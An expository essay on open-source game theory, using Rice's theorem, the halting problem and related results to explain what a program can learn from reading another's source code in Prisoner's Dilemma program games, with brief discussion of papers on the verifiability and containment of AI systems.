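# Rice's theorem and what an agent's source code reveals about its choices

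## What does it mean for one program to read another before choosing?

Open-source game theory is the study of strategic situations in which each agent can inspect the other's decision procedure before acting. The agents are usually computer programs that read each other's source code, the text a programmer writes to specify what a program will do. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) also applies the idea to human institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, shows that no algorithm can answer a nontrivial question about behaviour correctly for every program. Yet an agent that reads code to predict a choice seems to need such an algorithm. Working out whether it does requires a game, a few definitions and two old results about programs.

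### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most work in the field uses the same test case. In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gives a version from computing. Two programmers each decide whether to open their disk space to public use. Both do better if both open it than if neither does, but each does best by keeping their own space closed while the other's is open. In numbers, with player 1's payoff first:

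| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the program games researcher Caspar Oesterheld told a simple story that produces these payoffs. Two strangers can each either take 1 for themselves or give the other 3. Two givers get 3 each, two takers get 1 each, and a taker who meets a giver gets 4 while the giver gets nothing. Subtracting 1 from every payoff gives the table above and doesn't change which outcome a player prefers.

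If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 either way, so player 1 does not need to predict what player 2 will do. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Player 2 faces the same payoffs, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing their own choice alone. Both players get 0, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. If they played repeatedly, one might punish the other's defection in a later round, but they play this game only once.

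### The program game

In a program game built on the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player submits a program to choose for them. A computer runs each program with the other program's text as input, but doesn't tell it the other's move. The program's output, C or D, is its player's action, and the payoffs come from the same table. Critch and colleagues point out that this involves two games: the designers play a game of choosing programs, and the programs then play the Prisoner's Dilemma.

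The two simplest entries ignore what they receive:

```
CooperateBot(opponent_source):
    return C

DefectBot(opponent_source):
    return D

outcome(A, B):
    return ( A(source of B), B(source of A) )
```

We find outcome(CooperateBot, DefectBot) by running each program on the other's source code. CooperateBot receives DefectBot's two lines of code, which make the defection obvious, but it ignores them and returns C. DefectBot returns D. The outcome is (C, D), with payoffs of −1 for CooperateBot and 3 for DefectBot.

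A program equilibrium, a term that Tennenholtz introduced, is a set of submitted programs from which no player gains by switching to another program alone. For two players, write p(q) for the action that program p outputs when its input is the text of q, and u₁ for player 1's payoff. The pair (p, q) is a program equilibrium if, for every program p′ that player 1 could have submitted,

u₁( p(q), q(p) ) ≥ u₁( p′(q), q(p′) ),

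and the same holds for player 2. The two sides differ in two places, and the second is what makes program games interesting. In the plain Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who switches from C to D still faces the same opposing action as before. In the program game, a player who switches from p to p′ also changes the input of q, and q may respond with a different action.

Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium, because no program earns more than 0 against DefectBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that any equilibrium of the underlying game in which the players do not randomise becomes a program equilibrium when each action is replaced by the program that always plays it. Mutual defection can therefore still be an equilibrium outcome when programs can read each other's source code. Two CooperateBots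 do not form an equilibrium, because either player could earn 3 by submitting DefectBot instead.

In any equilibrium where two programs cooperate without using randomness, both must treat opponents differently based on their code. Suppose that p and q cooperate with each other and each player earns 2. If p also cooperated with DefectBot, player 2 could earn 3 by submitting DefectBot instead of q. So p has to output C when it reads q and D when it reads DefectBot, and by the same argument q has to tell p from DefectBot. Even CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, can do this.

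### Same behaviour, different text

An exact copy is a severe requirement, because programs with very different texts can act in the same way. Compare CooperateBot with this:

```
RoundaboutBot(opponent_source):
    if length(opponent_source) < 0:
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

No text has a negative length, so the line that returns D never runs, and RoundaboutBot outputs C on every input, just as CooperateBot does. A reader that only scanned for "return D" would still flag RoundaboutBot as a possible defector. Such scans also sometimes mistake a defector for a cooperator. Oesterheld told Filan about a tournament from around 2014 in which a number of entries checked the opponent's text for particular words. The winner, as he remembered it, had such words in its code and defected anyway.

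A syntactic property of a program is a property of its text, such as its length or whether it contains the words "return D". A semantic property depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs, so two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. Cooperating with DefectBot is a semantic property, even though it concerns a single input. A few matches cannot establish that two programs compute the same function, because that requires agreement on all inputs. For example, a program that cooperates with one particular text and defects otherwise behaves exactly like DefectBot in every match except the one against that text.

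We also can't get around the difference between text and behaviour by listing all the texts that produce a given behaviour, because every computable function has infinitely many programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* describes the standard trick, padding, which inserts one step that adds some number m and another that subtracts it. Each choice of m gives a new text for the same function.

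### Programs that may never stop

All the programs so far stop and output an action, but general-purpose programming languages do not guarantee this. For example, a program that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on in search of a number with some property will run forever if no such number exists. A program that stops with an answer on every input is called total.

Program games need a rule for programs that might never stop. Tennenholtz uses a small language without loops, in which every program stops. Duclaux and colleagues don't require programs to stop on every input, only when the input is another admitted program. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, mentions the option of counting a program that never stops as having chosen some default action, say D. This definition is clear, but a referee who had to apply it would run into the halting problem,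 the question of whether a given program stops on a given input.

A question about programs is *decidable* if some algorithm that always stops answers it correctly in every case. It is *confirmable* if some procedure eventually outputs yes whenever the answer is yes and never does so when the answer is no, though it may then run forever. (Textbooks usually call such questions "recursively enumerable" or "computably enumerable.") Halting is confirmable because a procedure can run the program and output yes if it stops. But an observer who has watched the program run for a million steps without stopping cannot tell from that alone whether it will stop at the next one.

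Halting is not decidable, and the proof that Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out takes only a few lines. Suppose there were an algorithm H that always stopped and correctly reported whether program p stops on input x. Then a programmer could use H as a part of another program:

```
Q(p):
    if H(p, p) = "stops":
        loop forever
    else:
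        stop
```

Given the text of any program p, Q does the opposite of what p does on that text. If Q stops when run on its own text, H must have output "stops", which makes Q loop. If Q does not stop, H must have output "does not stop", which makes Q stop. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It uses a table with one row for every program and one column for every program's text, where each cell records whether the row's program stops on the column's text. Q differs from every row in the cell where that row's program runs on its own text, and these cells form the diagonal. So Q has no row in a table that was supposed to have one for every program. Textbooks commonly credit the result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu found neither the halting problem nor this argument there. Stephen Kleene gave the argument in 1952,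 and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think Turing deserves qualified credit because his framework made all of this possible.

It follows that "this program never stops" is not even confirmable. If it were, one could alternate steps between the procedure that confirms stopping and the procedure that confirms never stopping. One of them would eventually output yes, and that would decide the halting problem. Waiting can therefore confirm that a program stops, but not that it never stops. Real tournaments use time limits to avoid waiting indefinitely. In one that Filan entered, the rules disqualified any program that ran for too long.

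### How a program gets hold of its own text

In the proof, Q received its own text as input. In a program game, each program receives the *opponent's* text. To calculate what the opponent will do, a program also needs its own text, because that is the opponent's input. Some authors supply each program with its own source code. Oesterheld generally does so, but notes that the same results hold without this, because a program can reproduce its own source code.

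That may sound impossible, since a text that contained a full copy of itself plus anything more would be longer than itself. The way out is to store a recipe for the text in place of a copy. Course notes from the University of Waterloo, *Recursion Theorem*, give an example in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap in it, marked %r. The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. \n turns into a line break and %% into a single %, so the output is exactly these two lines. Programmers call such a program a quine.

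Kleene's recursion theorem is the general version. For any program A that takes two inputs, the text of a program and a further input w, there is a program R that, on every input w, behaves as A would if given R's own text and w. So anything a program can do with a program's text, some program can do with its own. *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (Fenner, 2024) gives a construction of R.

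1. Write a program F that takes the text of any program M and outputs the text of a new program. On input w, the new program first runs M on M's own text and calls the output r. It then runs A on r and w.
2. Run F on the text of F, and let R be the program whose text comes out.
3. Now run R on some input w. Its first step is to run F on the text of F. The output of that, by the choice of R, is the text of R. So r is R's own text, and the second step runs A on exactly that.

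A programmer can therefore refer to "my own source" anywhere in a program, as if the text were already in memory. Fenner uses this to shorten proofs like the one above. Given a supposed H, one can write a program that obtains its own text, uses H to find out whether it will stop, and does the opposite, so H's output for this program is wrong either way.

The same freedom lets a designer write down the kind of agent that open-source game theory is after:

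```
ConditionalBot(opponent_source):
    if Predict(opponent_source, my_source) = C:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Here Predict stands for some method of finding out what the opponent will output when its input is this program's text. The rest of the code is trivial. Predict is hard to write because the opponent may contain the same lines with the roles reversed. Each program then tries to make its output depend on the other's, and information flows in a loop. The online essay *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* contrasts this with the two familiar arrangements, in which players move simultaneously or one after the other. The obvious way to implement Predict is to run the opponent, but if both programs begin by doing that, neither finishes. Rice's theorem extends the undecidability of halting to every nontrivial semantic property, including what a program outputs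 on a given input, so no version of Predict can work for every possible opponent.

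## What does Rice's theorem forbid, and what does it leave open?

Henry Gordon Rice proved the theorem in his 1951 doctoral thesis at Syracuse University. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, stated it for the sets of numbers that programs can list. Program games need the version that textbooks now give, which concerns the functions that programs compute:

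*A semantic property is decidable only if every program has it or no program has it.*

Mathematicians call a property trivial if every program has it or none does. "Cooperates when given DefectBot's source" is nontrivial, because CooperateBot has this property and DefectBot lacks it. The property is also semantic, so it is undecidable by Rice's theorem.

### From halting to cooperation

Take any agent A and let *a* be its source code. We can prove that "outputs C when given *a*" is undecidable by showing that an algorithm for it would also solve the halting problem. Suppose someone wants to know whether a program M stops on an input w. They write this program, with M and w filled in:

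```
Probe(opponent_source):
    run M on w
    return C
```

If M stops on w, Probe reaches its last line and outputs C on every text, including *a*; otherwise it never outputs anything. So Probe outputs C on *a* exactly when M stops on w. Probe can be written for any M and w without being run. An algorithm that decided the property could therefore determine from Probe's text whether M stops on w. No algorithm can do that for every M and w, so no algorithm decides the property. An argument that turns one question into another in this way is called a reduction.

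The same reduction proves the whole theorem. Let P be any nontrivial semantic property, and let SilentBot be a program that loops forever on every input. Suppose SilentBot lacks P. (If it has P, use the property of lacking P instead, since an algorithm that decides one also decides the other.) Pick a program Y that has P, and write a new program that first runs M on w and then runs Y on the input. If M halts on w, the new program computes the same function as Y, so it has P. If M never halts, the new program computes the same function as SilentBot, so it lacks P. An algorithm that decided P would therefore decide halting. This works only because P is semantic, since the new program matches Y or SilentBot in behaviour but not in text.

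An observer can still confirm that a program cooperates with A by running it on *a* and waiting for it to output C. The observer can't always confirm that a program doesn't cooperate, because confirming this for Probe would confirm that M never stops. So a referee who counts a program that never stops as having defected can confirm every case of cooperation, but not every case of defection.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a general form of this asymmetry. For any nontrivial property of a program's visible behaviour, the silent program either has the property or lacks it. No procedure can confirm that same answer for every program where it is correct, because a program that has done nothing so far may still act later.

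### Which properties can evidence confirm?

Rice also conjectured in 1953 which properties are confirmable. The conjecture was correct and is now called the Rice–Shapiro theorem, after Rice and Norman Shapiro. The theorem uses finite tables whose entries have the form "on this input, this output". A semantic property is confirmable exactly if some program can list a possibly infinite collection of such tables, where the programs with the property are those whose behaviour matches every entry of at least one table.

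For "outputs C when given *a*", one table with one entry is enough. For "cooperates with somebody", the collection has a single-entry table for each possible text. A procedure can confirm such a property by running the program on more and more inputs for more and more steps, and answering yes once all the entries of some table have come up. By the theorem, any semantic property that a procedure can confirm, even by reading the code, can also be confirmed this way.

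Two requirements follow, and reductions from halting explain both. The first is that a program can't lose a confirmable property by answering more inputs. Suppose that program F has P, and that program G lacks P but agrees with F wherever F stops and answers some further inputs. Given any program M and input w, write a program that, on input x, alternates step by step between running F on x and running M on w followed by G on x. It outputs the first answer from F or G. If M never stops on w, this program computes the same function as F, and if M stops, it computes the same function as G. A procedure that confirmed P would therefore confirm that M never stops on w, which no procedure can do in general.

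The other requirement is that finitely many answers are enough to establish the property. Suppose that F has P, but that every program that matches F on only finitely many inputs and loops on the rest lacks P. We can then write a program that, on input x, runs M on w for as many steps as x has characters. If M stops within those steps, the program loops forever. Otherwise it runs F on x. If M never stops, this program computes the same function as F, so it has P. If M stops after s steps, the program can answer only inputs shorter than s characters. There are finitely many of these, so it lacks P. Confirming that the program has P would therefore again confirm that M never stops.

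Some properties fail in both directions. A tournament organiser would like to know whether a program answers every opponent, meaning that it outputs C or D whatever text it receives. No finite table can establish this, because a table covers only finitely many opponents. "Leaves some opponent without an answer" isn't confirmable either, because SilentBot has this property and CooperateBot, which differs only by answering more inputs, lacks it. Pérez-Acle proves the same with two short programs. One of them works like Probe, and the other, written as a player, is:

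```
FadingBot(opponent_source):
    run M on w for length(opponent_source) steps
    if M stopped:
        loop forever
    else:
        return C
```

FadingBot answers every opponent if and only if M never stops on w, and the same condition determines whether Probe leaves opponents unanswered. To confirm either behaviour, the organiser would therefore need to confirm that M never stops on w.

### Cooperating with a copy of oneself

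Players often care whether a program cooperates with a copy of itself, that is, whether it outputs C when given its own text. This sounds like a question about behaviour, but it is not a semantic property, so Rice's theorem doesn't cover it. CliqueBot outputs C on its own text and D on everything else. Compare it with this:

```
QuoteBot(opponent_source):
    if opponent_source = "(the full text of CliqueBot)":
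        return C
    else:
        return D
```

The two programs give the same output on every input, so they compute the same function. But CliqueBot cooperates with a copy of itself, while QuoteBot outputs D when it reads its own copy, because its text is different from CliqueBot's. "Its own text" refers to a different input for each program, whereas "*a*" refers to the same input for all of them.

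Self-cooperation is undecidable all the same. By the recursion theorem, a programmer can use my_source in the following program for any M and w:

```
SelfProbe(opponent_source):
    if opponent_source = my_source:
        run M on w
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

SelfProbe cooperates with a copy of itself if and only if M stops on w, so an algorithm that decided self-cooperation would solve the halting problem. Probe would be enough to show this, since it cooperates with every text, including its own, if and only if M stops on w. But SelfProbe also shows that self-cooperation is undecidable even for programs known to defect against every text other than their own. An observer can still confirm that a program cooperates with itself by running it on its own text.

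Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, makes a similar distinction for AI between traits that depend only on the function a machine computes and traits that depend on how the machine computes it. Having exactly n internal states is a trait of the second kind, and it is nontrivial and decidable. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem does not in general establish that traits such as being moral or contained are undecidable. That is correct, but self-cooperation shows that a property the theorem does not cover may be undecidable for another reason.

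### Proving facts about one program

Rice qualified the theorem in the paper where he announced it: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Every algorithm that always gives an answer misjudges some program, but no program is misjudged by every such algorithm. For a single program and a yes-or-no question, either the algorithm that always outputs "yes" or the one that always outputs "no" is correct, and a proof can show the reader which one. For example, the fact that no text has a negative length is enough to prove that RoundaboutBot always cooperates.

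A single program can still be hard to predict. Pérez-Acle describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It performs the action if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which Pérez-Acle lists as open, is false. If "return C" replaces the forbidden action, the program becomes a player that cooperates if and only if the conjecture is false. To predict it, an opponent would have to settle the conjecture, and Rice's theorem has no bearing on whether anyone can do so.

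There is, however, a limit on what any *fixed* method of proof can establish about single programs. Choose a proof system that is sound, meaning that everything provable in it is true, and in which an algorithm can check whether a given text is a valid proof. Pérez-Acle's construction then gives a player like this:

```
ContraryBot(opponent_source):
    for each text t, shortest first:
        if t is a valid proof that ContraryBot never outputs C:
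            return C
```

If such a proof existed, ContraryBot would find it and output C, and the system would have proved something false. Since the system is sound, no such proof exists. ContraryBot therefore searches forever and never outputs C, which is true but which the system cannot prove. Pérez-Acle shows that if the code for checking proofs is n bits long, a program of about n bits is enough to produce an unprovable truth of this kind.

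Yet we assumed that the system is sound and showed that ContraryBot never outputs C. A stronger system that includes this assumption can prove it too, but that system has its own ContraryBot. So every fixed method of this kind misses some programs, though for each program it misses, some other method succeeds.

### Asking about the text, or restricting the language

Many useful questions are about a program's text or running time rather than the function it computes. An algorithm can decide how long a text is, whether it contains "return D" or whether it equals another text, because texts are finite. It can also decide whether a program outputs C on *a* within a million steps, by running it for that long. That property is not semantic, since a slower program for the same function might need more steps. The table compares several properties.

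| Property of a program | Semantic? | Confirmable when true? | Confirmable when false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs C when given A's source | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outputs C on at least one text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outputs C or D on every text | Yes | No | No |
| Outputs C when given its own text | No | Yes | No |
| Outputs C when given A's source, within a million steps | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is under 1,000 characters long | No | Yes | Yes |

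Another option is to admit only programs written in a language where every program stops. Tennenholtz's language without loops is a simple example, but Coq, which mathematicians use to write computer-checked proofs, and the programming language Idris are far more expressive. Both let a function call itself and can use a checker to confirm from the text that the calls must end, for instance because each call works on a smaller piece of the data than the last. Coq requires its functions to pass this check, while Idris makes it optional because, as Idris Community explains, no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program stops. By default, according to Idris' *Types and Functions*, the compiler requires only that a function have a case for every possible input, and such a function can still run forever.

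These checkers do not contradict Rice's theorem, because passing the check is a property of a program's text. Two programs can compute the same total function even though only one of them passes. Idris' *Theorem Proving* describes the checker as "necessarily conservative", meaning that it rejects some programs that do always stop, because it can't verify that they do.

If every admitted program stops, an outside observer can find out what any of them outputs on *a* by running it. This also works under the weaker requirement of Duclaux and colleagues, that admitted programs stop when they read each other, provided A is admitted. The hard part is then choosing which programs to admit. For example, CooperateBot and Probe form an acceptable set only if M stops on w, and no algorithm can decide that for every M and w.

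Even in a total language, questions about *all* of a program's outputs can remain undecidable. Rice proved that the theorem for sets still holds if every set is listed by a program that always stops. It holds even for the primitive recursive functions, which a programmer can compute using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start. A small change to FadingBot illustrates the point:

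```
LateBot(opponent_source):
    run M on w for length(opponent_source) steps
    if M stopped:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

LateBot always stops quickly, but it cooperates with some opponent if and only if M stops on w. So no algorithm can decide, for every program of this form, whether it ever cooperates. This is a serious obstacle to certifying a program for all future inputs. It matters less to a player, who only needs to know what the opponent does on one input, the player's own source code.

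A total language cannot contain an interpreter for all of its own programs, by a diagonal argument like the one for halting. A player written in such a language therefore can't have a routine that runs every opponent written in it. A program that tries to predict another by reading its code can still fail, even if the other program always stops.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, recommend the same kind of restriction for AI systems, which is to build them from components that developers have proved to have the desired property, using only operations that preserve it. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always stops, and if its input has L bits, a tester could in principle check all 2^L inputs, but that is far too many for realistic inputs. To avoid checking them all, they suggest checking each output as the system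 produces it and replacing any bad one with an acceptable default. They also warn that placing such a network inside an open-ended loop, as developers do when they build an agent, removes the guarantee that the whole system stops. A counter that ends the loop after a fixed number of steps restores that guarantee. In a program game, the equivalent is to run a player's program for a fixed number of steps and use D if it hasn't produced a move by then.

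### Answering "don't know"

A reader can also accept programs in any language and sometimes answer "don't know". Rice's theorem rules out a reader that always stops with a correct yes or no, but it allows one that sometimes gives neither answer and is right whenever it does give one.

This can be enough for a program equilibrium. With the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma table, suppose a player p outputs C only when it has established that the opponent outputs C on p's text. In every other case, including "don't know", p outputs D. An opponent that defects against p gets 0, because p also defects. An opponent that cooperates gets 2 if p establishes this and −1 if it doesn't. So no opponent can get more than 2. If two such players each establish that the other cooperates, both get 2 and neither designer can gain by submitting a different program.

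The definition of a program equilibrium covers every program that the other designer could have submitted, but p doesn't need to predict what all of them will do. It only needs to avoid cooperating with a defector. It therefore loses cooperation with programs that would have cooperated but whose code it couldn't interpret. Two such programs also need some way to recognise each other, which is harder than proving that RoundaboutBot cooperates, because each one's output depends on what the other will do.

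Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that few of them would force a checker to answer "don't know". The trouble comes from programs written to defeat the checker. Random programs are a poor guide to a game, though, because designers choose what they submit. Designers who hope for cooperation have a reason to write code that is easy to understand. Those who plan to defect have a reason to write confusing code, but this gains nothing against a player that defects when in doubt.

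### Does the theorem stop agents learning from each other's code?

The forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much from studying AI source* argues that, by Rice's theorem, no agent can reliably work out from an arbitrary agent's source code whether that agent has some property. Its writer had been reading about Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. Discussions of it often assume that agents can analyse each other's code in this way. If the writer is right, an agent could not tell which decision theory (rule for choosing between actions) another agent uses, and blackmail that relies on knowing this would fail. The writer thought that the problem would remain even for clones, since an agent couldn't reliably analyse its own code either. The post ends by asking what the writer has missed.

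One reply pointed out that the theorem concerns a single algorithm for all programs, so people can still prove things about specific ones. A program containing only "return 0" provably stops, although the halting problem is undecidable. Another reply mentioned Coq and Idris as languages whose compilers routinely prove that programs stop. (Idris does this only when the programmer asks for the check.) A third objected that the argument would imply that nobody can prove any property of any program.

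These replies refute the claim in the post's title. The writer's example, "Which decision theory does this agent use?", may also fall outside Rice's theorem. If the question is about how the agent reaches its choices, two agents could compute the same function while using different decision theories, so the property would not be semantic. It might still be undecidable, as self-cooperation is, but Rice's theorem would not be the reason. An agent can check whether another agent is its clone by comparing their source code character by character. If the code matches, and both agents are deterministic and receive the same input, the agent knows that they will make the same choice without having analysed what that choice is.

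An engineer who wants a predictable program can write one, but a player in a program game doesn't choose the opponent's program. Somebody who wants to mislead the player may have written it. Being able to prove things about simple programs like "return 0" doesn't help in this case. The player can instead defect whenever it is unsure what the opponent will do, though it will miss some chances to cooperate.

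The same dispute took place in AI safety. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argued that no algorithm can determine whether a superintelligent AI will cause harm. Its argument uses a program like Probe, which runs another program and then does something unsafe. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, and that engineers have proved that a particular operating system is correctly implemented. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection and assumed that a superintelligent machine might run arbitrary programs as parts of itself. CSER replied that developers could build a machine that doesn't, and added that even a system that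 is predictable in principle may be too complicated to predict in practice.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) treats safety as a semantic property, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can settle the question for one fixed, finite system, though it may take far too long. The paper also makes a bolder claim, that an algorithm can certify that a system that rewrites its own code will stay safe only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing. In support, Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem to prove that, for certain rewriting rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite preserves safety.

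That result about all programs does not establish the claim about each one, and a small example contradicts the claim. Let "safe" mean that a program answers every input. Suppose that the rewriting rule depends on the current program's output on input 0. If the output is 0, the rule produces a program that never stops. If it is any other number, the rule produces a program that adds 1 to each of the current program's outputs. This rule meets the conditions of Gumbau Mezquita's theorem. If the first program outputs 1 on every input, its successor outputs 2 on every input, the next one outputs 3, and so on. The behaviour changes at every rewrite, but a one-line proof by induction shows that every version answers every input. These programs are not general intelligences, but the theorem's conditions don't require them to be.

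## Does the code tell more than running the program would?

Anyone who has a program's source code can run it, but it is possible to run a program without having its code. We can see what the code adds by comparing two observers of the same player. A *reader* has the source code, while a *tester* can only give the program inputs and wait for outputs. The tester can keep many runs going at once, so a run that never ends doesn't delay the others. Both observers have unlimited time and want to establish the program's semantic properties, which are facts about the function it computes.

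*On the Information Carried by Programs About the Objects they Compute* (Hoyrup and Rojas, 2016) shows that, for deciding or confirming facts about the function a program computes, the only useful information the code gives beyond running the program is an upper bound on the length of the shortest program for that function. Often even that bound doesn't help.

### Partial and total functions

A program that may run forever on some inputs computes a *partial* function. For these programs, the reader of the code has no advantage over the tester who runs it. By Rice's theorem, neither can decide any nontrivial property of that function. By the Rice–Shapiro theorem, the reader can confirm a property only if a finite table of outputs establishes it, and the tester can confirm those properties too.

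If both observers know that the player always stops, so that it computes a *total* function, some nontrivial properties become decidable, such as whether the player outputs C on a given text. Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield proved in 1957, and Ceitin in another form in 1962, that the reader still can't decide more properties than the tester can. But Friedberg found in 1958 that the reader can *confirm* some properties that the tester can't.

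| | Deciding a property | Confirming a property |
|---|---|---|
| **Partial functions** | No advantage from the code (Rice) | No advantage (Rice–Shapiro) |
| **Total functions** | No advantage (Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield; Ceitin) | The reader can do more (Friedberg) |

### A property that only the reader can confirm

Friedberg's example is easiest to explain using *Kolmogorov complexity*, a concept from the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. Likewise, K(n) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the number n. For example, 2^1000 has 1,001 binary digits, but a very short program can output it.

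A number n is compressible if K(n) < log₂ n − 1, which means roughly that some program that outputs n is shorter than n written in binary. Infinitely many numbers are not compressible. For each m, there are 2^m numbers from 2^m to 2^(m+1) − 1 but fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, so at least one of these numbers has no program that short and so is not compressible.

We can number all possible opponent texts 0, 1, 2 and so on, from shortest to longest. A player has Friedberg's property if it never defects, or if the lowest-numbered text it defects against has a compressible number. A reader whose copy of the source code is L bits long can confirm this property as follows.

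1. Notice that if the player first defects against text n, its source code can be turned into a program for n. That program runs the player on texts 0, 1, 2 and so on until it outputs D, and then outputs the text's number. The additions take some fixed number of bits, c, so K(n) ≤ L + c.
2. Run the player on every text numbered below 2^(L+c+2).
3. If it cooperates with all of them, answer yes. Either it never defects or n is at least 2^(L+c+2). In the latter case log₂ n − 1 is at least L + c + 1, which is more than K(n), so n is compressible.
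4. If it defects, and does so first against text n, run all programs shorter than log₂ n − 1 bits side by side. Answer yes if one of them outputs n.

The tester cannot do this. To confirm the property for CooperateBot, it would have to answer yes after finitely many runs, all of which output C. But there is always an incompressible n larger than the number of any text tried so far. A player that defects only against text n would have given the same outputs, and it lacks the property.

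The reader's advantage here has no practical value, because step 2 takes more than 2^800 runs for a source of 100 characters at eight bits each.

### Why only the length matters

In this procedure the reader used the source code only to run it and to measure its length. Hoyrup and Rojas proved that no other use of the code would let the reader confirm more properties of total functions. A reader can confirm such a property if and only if a tester who knows some upper bound on K(f) can, and the length of any program for f is such a bound.

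*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, first published in 2001) contains a method that helps explain why knowing a program's length is so useful. Suppose the tester knows the length of the boxed program and can also count its steps. The tester lists every program of that length and crosses out each one whose outputs or step counts differ from the box's. Meanwhile, the tester runs the reader's procedure on the remaining programs, and answers yes once the procedure has returned yes for every program still on the list.

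The boxed program always stays on the list, so the tester never accepts a program that lacks the property. If the boxed program has the property, the tester eventually strikes out every program that computes a different function, and the procedure accepts all the programs that remain. Barak and colleagues use this method to decide properties, but it also works for confirming properties of total functions. Hoyrup and Rojas need a subtler proof, based on the recursion theorem, because their tester can't count steps and so can't strike out a program that merely stalls.

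A length and a box still can't fully replace the code, because the tester can't always work out a program for the boxed function. Suppose the tester knows that the box contains either DefectBot, which always defects, or LateBot, which cooperates only with texts at least as long as the number of steps M takes to stop on w. Suppose also that the tester has a method that always ends by producing a correct program. With DefectBot in the box, the method ends after trying texts of at most u characters, for some u. If LateBot also defects against all of those texts, the method produces the same program for it, so LateBot must always defect. M therefore stops on w within u steps or never, and the tester could solve the halting problem by running M for u steps.

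If all players use a language in which every program stops, the reader can *decide* more than the tester as well. Hoyrup and Rojas give an example for primitive recursive programs, whose loops all have a fixed number of rounds. Let h be a computable function that grows without limit. The question is whether, for every n, some program in the language shorter than h(n) bits matches the player's outputs on the first n texts. Once h(n) exceeds the length of the player's source code, that source code is such a program, so the reader has only finitely many values of n to check. The tester never knows whether later outputs will be too irregular for any program that short to match.

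### When time is limited

So far, both observers have had unlimited time. When time is limited, the code can be far more useful. Researchers usually study this with circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number n of input bits. A circuit always finishes, so a tester can learn everything about its function by trying all 2^n inputs, and the question is whether there is a faster way.

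For some questions, nobody knows whether reading the code gives an advantage over running it. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) considers whether a circuit ever outputs 1. Someone who can only run the circuit may need to try all 2^n possible n-bit inputs to find out. With the circuit's description in hand, this is the circuit satisfiability problem, which has no known efficient algorithm.

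For other questions the reader certainly does better. Barak and colleagues asked whether an *obfuscator* could take away the reader's advantage. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it computes the same function and is not much longer or slower, but so that anything an observer can efficiently work out from the new text could also be worked out efficiently by a tester. They proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Their argument starts with two programs that contain secret strings α and β, each k bits long and chosen at random:

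```
Lock(x):
    if x = α:
        return β
    else:
        return a string of k zeros

Checker(program):
    if program(α) = β:
        return 1
    else:
        return 0
```

Checker also needs a time limit, in case the program it receives never stops. A reader can run Checker on the text of Lock and get 1, however thoroughly somebody has scrambled the two texts. If a program that always returns zeros takes Lock's place, the reader gets 0, unless β is all zeros. So one run is enough to tell the two cases apart. A tester with two boxes would have to guess α to get anything but zeros out of Lock, and if k is 100, each guess succeeds with probability 2^−100. The tester can't give Lock to Checker either, because Checker needs a text and the tester has only a box.

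Barak and colleagues then join the two programs into one, with an extra input bit that selects which part to run. Circuits take more work because a circuit's input may be too short to hold the circuit's own description. The solution uses encryption and assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It produces a family of circuits whose original source code a reader can efficiently rebuild from *any* circuit that computes the same function. An efficient tester can't even guess one particular bit of information about that source code noticeably better than by chance.

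This doesn't contradict Hoyrup and Rojas, because a tester with unlimited time could try every possible α. It also doesn't mean that code is always easy to understand. The functions in the proof are contrived, and Barak and colleagues don't rule out weaker kinds of obfuscation, such as one that only makes it hard to tell which of two equally long circuits for the same function was scrambled.

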